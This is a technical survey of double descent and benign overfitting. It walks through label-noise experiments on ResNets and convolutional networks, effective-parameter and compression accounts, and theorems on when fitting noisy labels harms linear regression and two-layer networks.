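Researchers observed this peak long before it had a common name. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier described it for minimum-norm linear classifiers in 1989. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla studied it in 1991 through the eigenvalues of the input covariance, and Opper and Duin reported similar curves in the 1990s. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named it "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and showed the same pattern in random features, decision-tree ensembles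 and neural networks.

They trained both layers of neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, using squared loss and no explicit penalty. Test error peaked at about 50 hidden units and fell again in wider networks. A network of that width has about 40,000 weights, roughly the number of values it has to fit (ten outputs for each of the 4,000 images). When training adjusts both layers, the peak can therefore occur with far fewer hidden units than samples. The 2014 width experiments used a different loss and showed no such peak on MNIST, so the peak does not appear under every training procedure.

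Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether a tuned penalty also removes the peak outside linear regression. They first used random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. With 500 training images and a growing number of features, weakly penalised models showed double descent, while the best penalty prevented it. The same happened with 500 features and a growing number of images.

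They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, for one million steps of SGD. They chose this setting because double descent appears there without the wrong labels that ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 add to study it. With little or no weight decay, test error rose and then fell again as the networks widened, but it fell almost steadily when weight decay was tuned for each width. No single value of λ was best at every width, so a fixed value can leave part of the peak that tuning would remove.

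## ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels

Double descent is easiest to see in deep networks when some training labels are wrong. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width until the larger ones had memorised thousands of wrong labels. The 2014 width experiments changed only 5% of the labels, so the 2019 experiment is a harder test of whether fitting noise does harm.

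### The width experiment

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and its width is its number of filters. Nakkiran and colleagues gave each layer in four successive groups k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters respectively, and increased k up to 64, its value in the standard network.

A ResNet-18 with k filters in its first layer has about 2,700k² weights. It has more weights than the 50,000 training images once k reaches 5, and at k = 64 it has about 11 million, or 220 per image. Even the widest network, with k = 64, has fewer than 5,000 filters, so it has more hidden units than training samples only if we count each filter as a separate unit at every image position. The first layer alone then has 65,536 units.

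Each training image had a fixed probability of receiving a wrong label, drawn at random from the other nine classes. The probabilities were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20%, and at 20% about 10,000 labels were wrong. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for 4,000 passes through the data, or about 1.6 million steps. The images were randomly cropped and flipped, but there was no weight decay or other explicit penalty.

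With 15% label noise, test error first fell as the networks widened, then rose to a peak near the width at which they could just fit the training set, and then fell again up to k = 64. The paper reports the errors only as curves. The 15% curve is measured against noisy test labels, which makes the differences between networks look smaller. A network that misclassifies a share e of the test images has an error of about 0.15 + 0.83e on those labels, so even a perfect network has an error of 15%.

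*Reproducing deep double descent*, a student's reproduction, is weaker evidence but ranks seven widths. With 10% label noise, the order from worst to best was k = 1, 2, 8, 16, 4, 32 and 64. The networks with k = 8 and 16 did worse than the narrower one with k = 4, but the two widest did better than all three.

With correct labels, the CIFAR-10 curve has a plateau near the interpolation threshold instead of a peak. On CIFAR-100, both ResNet-18 and a five-layer convolutional network have a peak even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the network and the labels causes the peak, and that random noise is one way to create this mismatch. If a complicated but deterministic rule produced the wrong labels, a perfect predictor would exist, yet a network unable to discover the rule would behave as if the labels were random.

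The peak is attributed, as for least squares, to the lack of alternative fits near the threshold. Taking a majority vote among five networks, each trained with its own random set of wrong labels, helped most near the peak, as one would expect if the predictions there depend heavily on which labels are wrong.

### Effective model complexity

The position of the peak depends on the labels and the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the training time.

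Their hypothesis compares this quantity with the actual number of training samples, n:

| Effective model complexity | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiently smaller than n | Test error falls |
| Close to n | Test error may fall or rise |
| Sufficiently larger than n | Test error falls |

The hypothesis is hard to test because "sufficiently smaller" and "sufficiently larger" have no formal definition. The width of the middle range depends on the data and the training procedure in ways the authors say they do not fully understand. If test error rises in a very wide network, one can always say that the network is still in the middle range. A missing peak does not refute the hypothesis either, because the hypothesis also allows test error to fall in the middle range.

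The choice of ε is also arbitrary. Nakkiran and colleagues use 0.1, but with 20% label noise a network can reach a training error of 10% while leaving half of the wrong labels unfitted.

Effective model complexity helps to locate the peak, but it does not explain why the error falls afterwards. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), a longer post on the same work, illustrates the fall with polynomials fitted to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial of just high enough degree to fit all the points matched the true curve very badly, but one of degree 1,000 also fitted them all and stayed close to the curve.

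A reader pointed out that this result depended on how the polynomial's terms were scaled. In the original basis, the degree-1,000 term needs a coefficient about 45 times as large as the constant term's to contribute equally, so a small norm favours low degrees. When the reader rescaled the terms to equal size, the high-degree polynomial overfitted badly. Rescaling changes which exact fit has the smallest norm, but not how many points the polynomial can fit. The second descent therefore requires a suitable implicit regulariser as well as spare capacity.

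### How training time, augmentation and data move the peak

Anything that makes the training set harder to fit moves the peak towards wider networks. Random cropping and flipping do this because the network has to fit many versions of each image. Adding label noise or training samples does too.

Training a network for longer lets it fit more samples. With 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet-18 fell early in training, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. Nakkiran and colleagues call this epoch-wise double descent, and they observed it with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In small networks, the error fell throughout training.

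The second fall in test error sometimes ends below the first minimum, as in some runs with 10% noise. In the student's reproduction with 20% noise, the larger networks' test error never returned to its earlier minimum. Training past the peak can therefore undo overfitting, but it is not reliably better than stopping before the peak.

Stopping training at the best time usually removes the peak in test error as width increases, because the networks never fit the noise. One exception is ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where the peak remained even with the best stopping time for each width. Weight decay also limits how much a network can fit. When Nakkiran and colleagues varied its strength from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, weakening it had much the same effect as widening the network.

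More training data lowers the whole error curve but also moves its peak towards larger models, and the two effects can cancel. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, quadrupling the number of training images did not reduce the test error across a range of widths.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate from German to English on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples, with no added noise. For some intermediate model sizes, test loss was higher with 18,000 samples than with 4,000. The models trained for a fixed 80,000 steps. When training stopped at the best time instead, more data always helped.

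### A second rise at large widths

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman reported in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2024) that, with enough label noise, the test loss eventually rises again as the network gets wider. They call this the final ascent. According to the hypothesis, test error should instead keep falling once a network is wide enough.

Most of their CIFAR experiments used ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, with widths scaled in the same way. Symmetric noise shuffles the labels of a given share of the images. Asymmetric noise imitates systematic mistakes, such as labelling trucks as cars or cats as dogs. The CIFAR-10 results include:

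| Training images | Loss | Noise | Weight decay | Final rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Squared | 20% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| 10,000 | Squared | 20% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| 10,000 | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | No |
| 2,500 | Cross-entropy | 60% symmetric | 0.001 | Yes |
| 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 40% symmetric | 0.0005 | No |
| 50,000 | Cross-entropy | 30% asymmetric | 0.0005 | Yes |

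The networks with squared loss trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and the others for 500. Doubling the weight decay produced the rise at 20% noise, and using more images removed it at 60%. The type of loss also seems to matter a lot. With 10,000 images and a weight decay of 0.001, squared loss led to a rise at 20% noise, but cross-entropy did not, even at 60%.

These results are for test loss, and a final rise in loss need not mean a rise in the error rate. In the earlier CIFAR-10 results of Soudry and colleagues, the loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes.

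Surprisingly, stronger regularisation makes the rise more pronounced. Xue and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that has d inputs, p linear hidden units with fixed random incoming weights, and outgoing weights trained by ridge regression. They assume many more samples than inputs. The harm from label noise then depends on κ, the noise variance divided by the ratio of samples to inputs.

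The second column below gives the errors from their formulas with κ = 0.64 and a moderate penalty. The third column uses the best penalty for each width instead. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Hidden units per input, p/d | Error, same penalty at every width | Error, best penalty at each width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

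The error rises in the second column because a fixed penalty on the outgoing weights alone has less effect as the network widens, as in the earlier example of one unit split into 100 copies. A network of intermediate width benefits from the penalty, while a very wide one behaves almost as if there were none. The final rise disappears if the penalty grows with the width.

This explanation may not hold for the ResNets. Their weight decay applies to every layer, and in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a penalty on both layers does not weaken in this way. A weakening penalty also cannot be the full explanation, because in two-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST with heavy noise, the variance of the predictions rose again at large widths even without weight decay. It is still unknown whether tuning the penalty for each width would remove the final rise in trained networks.

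Xue and colleagues also found the rise with ELR, a training method designed to resist wrong labels. It appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at 40% symmetric noise, where ordinary training showed no rise. A method that protects moderately wide networks from noise may therefore protect very wide ones less.

Another way to reduce capacity is to keep the width and remove a random share of the weights before training. In the simplified theory, keeping half of the weights has the same effect as doubling the ridge penalty. In a ResNet-34 with 50% symmetric noise, removing weights gave a lower test loss than any weight decay Xue and colleagues tried. The lowest losses came from wide networks with few of their weights left, which suggests that width itself does not cause the harm.

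### Counting effective parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that some double descent curves come from plotting two different ways of growing a model on one axis. They re-examined the experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression in which Belkin and colleagues introduced the term.

A decision tree gains parameters as it grows more leaves, but it cannot have more leaves than training samples. To add parameters beyond that point, Belkin and colleagues averaged over more trees. Test error follows a U or L shape as leaves are added, and it falls steadily as trees are added. Joining the two curves produces the peak, and switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees moves or removes it.

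The effect of adding features also changes in linear regression, though less visibly. Below the threshold, each new feature adds a coefficient that the data determine. Above it, the minimum-norm interpolator is equivalent to a regression on n features constructed from all the original ones. Adding more original features then improves the n constructed features without increasing their number.

Curth and colleagues replace the number of weights with a measure of how strongly predictions depend on individual labels. All the methods they study predict a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁y₁ + … + sₙyₙ, with weights that depend on the new input. The effective number of parameters is

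n · (s₁² + … + sₙ²), averaged over new inputs.

This number is 1 for predicting the mean of all labels, n for copying the label of the nearest training sample, and n/k for averaging the labels of the k nearest. The test errors in their experiments form U shapes again when plotted against it.

The measure can be worked out for the earlier least-squares example with 250 samples, inputs that vary equally in all directions, and no penalty:

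| Coefficients | Effective parameters | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 251 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 0.96 |
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the largest model is the simplest, which is consistent with its very small norm. But the number of effective parameters measures only sensitivity to noise. The model with 5,000 coefficients has fewer effective parameters than the one with 25, yet its error is about 30 times as large because it misses most of the signal. The number of effective parameters can explain why fitted noise does less harm in larger models, but it doesn't determine whether those models predict well.

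Curth and colleagues deliberately leave the question open for deep networks, which is the main limit of their argument. In the ResNet-18 experiment, only k changes, with no obvious switch from one kind of growth to another. A hidden switch may still exist, as it does in linear regression, but observing the peak does not require assuming one.

### How often the peak appears in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, describe double descent as an edge case with little practical relevance. They expect no peak in test error under suitable regularisation, including early stopping, and note that studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not show one.

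In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Liu and Flanigan (2023) trained models with random features on MNIST and found that the double-descent peak appears only if the optimiser reaches a very low training loss. Small learning rates, large batches and badly scaled features each removed the peak without any explicit penalty. Training ten times longer brought it back. For the peak to reappear, models usually had to train for 200 to 400 times as long as they needed to reach zero training error. As in the least-squares example, the most harmful directions near the threshold are also the slowest to learn.

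Regularisation does not always prevent a rise. With correct labels, the CIFAR-100 peak remained despite early stopping, and the final rise in Xue and colleagues' experiments appeared with a commonly used weight decay and 30% asymmetric noise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) also reports double descent in modular arithmetic with wrong labels across several optimisers, including AdamW, although these are small artificial tasks. The absence of a peak in language models is weak evidence to the contrary, because a model that sees most of its text only once is far from fitting it exactly.

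Jeffares and van der Schaar do not dispute that the peak exists, and they value it as a test case for broader theories. Its rarity in tuned training is informative about the role of regularisation, because whether the same architecture has a peak depends on how far training is allowed to fit the noise.

### A compression account

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, ask which part of the test loss produces the peak. Their starting point is that a model's log loss equals the length of the code needed to record the labels using its predictions. They bound the excess loss by the sum of four terms:

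- a term for the mismatch between the true distribution and the best the network can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right weights in advance;
- the cost of choosing a particular prior, meaning a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data;
- the gap between one trained network and a Bayesian average over many networks, each weighted by its prior probability and its fit to the data.

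The second term cannot fall when a larger class of networks contains the smaller one, so it cannot explain the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term, the extra error from relying on one network, explains it.

One experiment used five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10, to compare ordinary SGD with an approximate Bayesian average of eight runs that added random noise to every step. With 20% label noise, test loss had a clear peak for the individual networks but not for the average.

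Making all the labels random reduces the mismatch term to zero, because a network can represent the true distribution by giving every class a probability of 10%. With all labels random and k = 14, the average had a test loss of 2.303, almost exactly the best possible value, ln 10. Individual SGD networks had a mean loss of 8.659, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.02% for the correct label, so they were extremely confident in predictions no better than guesses.

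However, the Bayesian runs also use a Gaussian prior on the weights, which acts as weight decay, whereas the SGD networks had no penalty. At k = 14, the strength of this weight decay ranges from about 0.0003 to 0.005 in the convolutional layers. Averaging 16 ordinary SGD networks on random labels reduced the peak but did not remove it. With 20% noise, averaging 32 or more removed the peak in the error rate. Averaging and explicit regularisation may therefore both contribute to the result.

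Cheng and Spiegel also acknowledge that their bound may be loose, that they did not estimate all its terms, and that the random-label result does not show that the last term dominates elsewhere. They identify a likely source of the peak but do not yet explain why a single network improves again as it widens. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) suggests this may be because larger models in the second descent can fit the data equally well while being more compressible.

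In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a network's predictions with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. They found that double descent comes from the final linear layer, not from the features that feed it. If this holds more widely, a network can learn useful features even at the peak in test error, and wrong labels mainly harm the linear layer on top of them.

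## When fitting noise does no harm in linear regression and two-layer networks

The widest ResNets suffered less from memorised wrong labels than those near the peak, but such experiments cannot show whether the remaining harm would vanish with more data. There is a nearly complete answer for linear regression. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and its excess error still tends to zero as the number of samples n grows. They proved that whether this happens depends on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions. A few directions have to capture the signal, and a very large number of low-variance ones have to absorb the noise.

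### The theorem for the minimum-norm interpolator

We can choose axes so that the coordinates of an input are uncorrelated, and order them by variance, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ ≥ …. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The label is a linear function of the input with coefficient vector β, plus noise of variance σ². Training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, the solution that gradient descent finds when started from zero.

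Call the first k directions strong and the rest weak. Two effective ranks measure how many weak directions there are in practice:

r_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …) / μ_{k+1},

R_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)² / (μ_{k+1}² + μ_{k+2}² + …).

Both effective ranks equal the number of weak directions when those directions all have the same variance, and are much smaller when a few dominate. For example, with one weak direction of variance 1 and 100 of variance 0.01, r_k is 2 and R_k is about 4, although there are 101 directions. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) describes a large effective rank as a set of roughly equal small variances, over which the cost of overfitting can spread evenly.

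The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1 that depends only on how often the inputs take extreme values. For Gaussian noise, a fixed confidence level and r₀ below n, the theorem bounds the excess error, up to constants, by

‖β‖²μ₁·√(r₀/n) + σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is again the error from lost signal. The k*/n term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy samples. The n/R_{k*} term comes from the noise that the model stores in the weak directions.

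Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected excess error is at least a constant fraction of σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so the noise part of the upper bound can be improved by at most a constant factor. If k* exceeds a certain share of n, or if no k qualifies, this error is at least a constant multiple of σ². Benign overfitting in this setting therefore requires far more directions than samples.

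### 100,000 weak directions

Take n = 1,000 samples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001. The weak variances sum to 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, which is much smaller than n. At k = 10 both effective ranks are 100,000, or 100 times n, so k* is 10 unless b exceeds 100. The noise part of the bound is

σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000) = 0.02σ².

The model fits every noisy label exactly, but the noise increases the error on new inputs by only about 2% of the noise variance.

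With only 2,000 weak directions of the same variance, both effective ranks at k = 10 fall to 2,000. The last term is then 0.5σ² if b is at most 2. If b is larger, no k qualifies, and the theorem implies that the harm is at least a constant multiple of σ². The exact formula for isotropic data gives similar results for the weak directions on their own, with the noise adding about 0.01σ² for 100,000 directions and about σ² for 2,000.

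The signal term is pessimistic here. With r₀ = 20 it is about 0.14‖β‖². Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, sharpened it by treating the strong and weak directions separately. Up to constants, the signal lost in the strong directions is

(β₁²/μ₁ + … + β_k²/μ_k) · ((μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)/n)²,

which is at most 0.0001‖β‖² in the example. The model learns essentially nothing about the true coefficients in the weak directions, so any signal there is lost entirely. The target therefore has to depend mainly on the strong directions.

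### Weak directions as a hidden ridge penalty

Weak directions create a ridge penalty in the same way as a very wide layer of random ReLU units, by adding to the diagonal of the matrix of inner products between training inputs. In the example, the weak coordinates add about 10, the sum of their variances, to each input's inner product with itself. Between two different inputs, they mostly cancel and add only about ±0.03. The effect is roughly that of ridge regression on the ten strong coordinates with λ = 10.

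The theorem requires r_k to be well above n because the small off-diagonal entries can still add up. For Gaussian inputs with 100,000 weak directions, random matrix theory gives eigenvalues between about 8 and 12 for the weak part, so the penalty is nearly the same for every pattern of labels. With 2,000 weak directions, the sum of variances is 0.2, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.02 to 0.6. Some patterns of noise then have almost no penalty, and fitting them takes large coefficients.

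In a strong direction, s² is about n, so a penalty of 10 shrinks the learned coefficient by only 1%. Adding more weak directions reduces the harm from noise but strengthens the penalty:

| Weak directions of variance 0.0001 | Hidden penalty | Noise part of the bound | Share of strong signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.51σ² | below 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.11σ² | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.02σ² | 0.01% |
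| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01σ² | 25% |

The noise column omits constants and sets k* = 10. The last column uses the ridge regression formula, in which the share of squared signal lost is (λ/(n + λ))². The sum of the weak variances therefore has to be small compared with n, while their number has to be large.

In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues use the term self-induced regularisation for this hidden penalty, which comes from the spectrum of the data. They distinguish it from implicit regularisation, through which gradient descent selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. Benign overfitting requires both, because other exact fits to the same data can put the noise into the strong directions.

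With the same numbers, the memorised noise barely affects a new prediction. After the strong directions have fitted the signal, the residual on training sample i is about its label noise, εᵢ. The weak coefficients are roughly the sum of all the inputs' weak parts, each multiplied by εᵢ/10. On training sample i, its own contribution is 10 · εᵢ/10 = εᵢ, which reproduces the noise exactly. On a new input, each of the 1,000 residuals contributes only about 0.03σ/10, with a random sign. Their sum is about 0.1σ, which when squared gives the 0.01σ² in the bound.

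The solution's norm still grows with n, as the variation norm does when a network fits wrong labels. The weak coefficients have a squared norm of about nσ²/10, or 100σ² here, but they do little harm because they lie in directions where new inputs hardly vary.

With an explicit penalty as well, Tsigler and Bartlett proved that the last part of the noise bound becomes

n(μ_{k+1}² + μ_{k+2}² + …) / (λ + μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)².

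With 2,000 weak directions, choosing λ = 10 reduces this part from 0.5 to about 0.0002, though the model no longer fits the labels exactly. With 100,000 weak directions, the data already act as a penalty of 10, so adding a small explicit one changes little. The hidden penalty can also be too strong. With ten million weak directions, λ = −900 would lower the total penalty to about 100 and reduce the share of the signal that is lost from 25% to about 1%. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that negative penalties can help when the variances drop sharply to a plateau and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

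### Minimum-norm solutions for other norms

Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other optimisers favour other norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, point out that in various settings Adam selects the exact fit whose largest coefficient, in absolute value, is smallest. Theorems about the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm do not cover that solution.

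Their main theorem covers ℓp norms for every p above 1. An ℓp norm sums the p-th powers of the coefficients' absolute values, then takes the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute coefficient. The theorem requires independent input coordinates and independent label noise, with extreme values no more common than under a suitable Gaussian, but neither has to be Gaussian. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) had already covered general norms using similar effective ranks, but it required Gaussian inputs.

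Suppose that there are S strong coordinates, which carry all the signal, and N weak ones of variance v. Let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that S is much smaller than n, overfitting is benign if

v · N^(2/q) · S^max(2/p − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ N^min(2/q, 1).

For p = 2, the condition says that n must be much larger than the sum of the weak variances and much smaller than their number, as in the 2019 theorem. For the earlier spectrum with 100,000 weak directions, the limits are:

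| Norm | n must be far above | n must be far below |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 0.5 | 2,154 |
| p = 2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| p = ∞ | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

With n = 1,000, the Euclidean norm satisfies both conditions easily, while p = 1.5 only barely satisfies the second. For p = ∞ no sample size satisfies both, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This norm counts only the largest coefficient, so it is no larger when all 100,000 weak coordinates have coefficients of the same size than when just one does, and the fitted model can use them to fit part of the signal. For p = ∞ to work with n = 1,000 and the same number of weak coordinates, their variance would have to be far below 0.0000001. Overfitting the same data can therefore be provably benign for one optimiser and unresolved for another. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so failing them does not prove harm.

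When p = 1, so the norm is the sum of absolute values, benign overfitting can fail completely. Earlier work had shown that, with Gaussian inputs and a suitable covariance, the excess error shrinks like σ²/log(d/n). Barzilai and Shamir replaced the Gaussian inputs with random signs of fixed size and constructed noise for which the excess error is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5.

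The example has so many coordinates that every pattern of n signs is likely to occur among them. The size of the coefficients needed to fit the residuals is then proportional to the largest residual rather than to their Euclidean length, so a single extreme label can determine the coefficient of the strong input. The example disproves a general theorem, but it needs more than 2n·2ⁿ coordinates (over 40 million for 20 samples), so it doesn't show that the failure is common.

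### Networks trained on noisy clusters

The solution a trained network reaches has no formula, so a proof has to follow gradient descent itself. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) does this for a classification problem with two clusters. The cluster centres lie at opposite points, each at distance a from the origin, and each input is a centre plus random noise of about unit variance in each of d dimensions. A share η of the labels is wrong, and an adversary may choose which ones.

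The network has one hidden layer and a smoothed leaky ReLU, which passes on a reduced version of negative sums instead of zero. Training adjusts only the incoming weights, by gradient descent on the logistic loss with no penalty. With high probability the network fits every label, including the wrong ones, and its test error is at most

η + 2·exp(−na⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. The error therefore approaches the unavoidable η when na⁴ is much larger than d.

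A linear classifier that adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, can fit wrong labels and still classify new inputs accurately. With n = 1,000, d = 7 million, a² = 1,000 and 100 wrong labels, the 900 correct samples outweigh the 100 wrong ones and give a new input a score of about (900 − 100) · 1,000 = 800,000 towards the correct class. The random part of the score has a standard deviation of about 87,000, so mistakes are extremely rare. A training input with a wrong label is itself part of the sum, which adds its squared length, about 7 million, towards the wrong label. This easily outweighs the 800,000 towards the correct class.

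Although a network trained by gradient descent does not compute this simple sum, Frei and colleagues proved that the losses on all the samples fall at about the same rate, so the wrong labels never gain much more influence than the correct ones. The proof requires the training inputs to be almost perpendicular to one another. Two noise vectors have an inner product of about √d, and in the worst case n of these add up to n√d. This sum is smaller than an input's squared length, d, only if d exceeds n². The theorem therefore assumes that d is at least a constant times the larger of n² log n and na².

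The result holds for any width, from a single hidden unit to more hidden units than samples. In the example, a single hidden unit has 7 million weights. The network can memorise noise because the inputs have so many dimensions, whatever the number of hidden units. The result also does not depend on the kernel regime, because the weights move far from their initial values in a single step and then grow without limit.

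*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) instead analyses the stationary points of the margin problem, which gradient descent on homogeneous networks tends towards, so its account of benign overfitting does not depend on the details of training. For n samples in d dimensions, grouped into k clusters, one of its conditions is that na⁴ be much larger than k²d, where a is the distance from the origin to the nearest cluster centre. In one of its examples, n grows like d^(1/5), so 1,000 samples would correspond to about 10¹⁵ input dimensions.

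### A threshold between benign and harmful overfitting

Upper bounds on the test error do not show when overfitting becomes harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) identifies both when it is harmless and when it is harmful in a simplified model of images. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One is a fixed signal vector of length a, multiplied by the label, and the other is random noise. A network can classify the training set by learning the signal or by memorising the 1,000 or so noise patches, but memorising them does not help it classify new inputs.

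All the samples push the filters towards the same signal vector, but only one sample pushes them towards each noise patch. The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. The network uses the activation max(0, z)^q, with q above 2. Up to logarithmic factors, it learns the signal if n times the q-th power of this ratio is above a constant. If the product is below a constant, the test loss stays above a positive constant. With q = 3 and n = 1,000, the product is 8 for a ratio of 0.2 and 0.125 for a ratio of 0.05.

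Memorisation means something different in this result than in the earlier ones, because the training labels contain no errors. In the favourable case, the network fits the labels by learning the signal and does not memorise the noise patches. The result therefore does not show that a network can memorise wrong labels harmlessly.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) added randomly flipped labels and used the ordinary ReLU in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. If the noise has unit variance in each dimension and a share η of the labels is flipped, the boundary between harmless and harmful overfitting again depends on na⁴/d. When this ratio is above one constant, the test error is at most η plus an exponentially small term. When it is below another constant, the test error is at least η + 0.1, although the network still fits the training set. For n = 1,000 and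 d = 7 million, the boundary is at a squared signal length of around 84, up to constants, while the squared length of the noise is about 7 million. The network can therefore learn a signal that is very weak in any one image, because the signal recurs in all of them.

The three theorems differ greatly in what they require:

| Theorem | Wrong labels | Input dimension d, up to constants | Hidden units or filters H |
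|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Small constant share | At least n² log n | Any number |
| Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | None | At least H⁴n⁴, with logarithmic factors | At least a power of log d |
| Kou and colleagues | Small constant share | At least n², with logarithmic factors | From about log n to exponential in n |

All three results require the input dimension d to be far larger than the number of samples n. In Cao and colleagues' result, the required dimension also grows with the network's width, and it exceeds 10²⁵ for 1,000 samples and 2,000 filters. The other two allow more hidden units than samples without requiring d to grow with the width, but they require the noise rate to be no higher than a small constant whose value is not given.

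### Spectra of real data

For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, the linear theorem arguably holds only for artificial spectra. If the i-th variance is 1/i², then r_k is about k, so r_k reaches bn only when k is larger than n, and the harm from fitting noise never vanishes. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances proportional to 1/(i·(log i)^γ) are benign only if the fixed exponent γ exceeds 1. Slightly raising or lowering the power of i breaks the result.

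The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The strong variances can then decay exponentially, provided that every direction also has a little independent noise. The total variance of this noise must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues consider this the more typical case.

Such a spectrum also need not be exact. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) proves that changing a covariance matrix by any matrix of rank k shifts the noise part of the error by at most 3k/n times the noise variance. With 1,000 samples, changes of any size in ten directions add at most 0.03 times the noise variance. The theory was accurate on random features of real images wherever the standard large-sample approximation was, but the paper describes a structured change for which no theory based only on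 the spectrum can work.

It is more doubtful whether trained networks have the long, flat tail that the theorem requires. Bartlett and colleagues noted that in the kernel regime the spectrum decays slowly and the dimension is very large but finite, but their theorem assumed independent coordinates, which the kernel features do not have. Tsigler and Bartlett removed this assumption from their main upper bound. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) suggests that classification also needs a few strong directions and a tail of high effective rank.

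But Mallinar (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found that kernels for wide ReLU networks have less favourable, power-law spectra, for which fitting noise does bounded harm that does not vanish. Deep networks trained to interpolation behaved the same way, while overfitting was benign in those stopped early. For standard networks, the benign theorem is therefore better at explaining why memorised noise does limited harm than at predicting that it does none.

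### Lowering the required dimension

The theorems on clusters require an input dimension at least on the order of n² log n, which is about 27 billion for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each image has only 3,072 numbers. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) reduced the requirement to a constant times n for leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss, which is zero once a sample's score reaches 1.

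In their model, each input has a squared length of about 1, a share γ of which comes from the signal, and k of the n training labels are wrong. They proved that overfitting is benign if γ is at least of order 1/k, and harmful, with a test error of at least 1/8, if γ is at most of order 1/d. The proof does not require the inputs to be perpendicular. Gradient descent reaches zero loss in finitely many steps. After adjusting for width, the norm of the weights it finds is at most a constant multiple of the smallest norm a linear classifier with the same margin can have.

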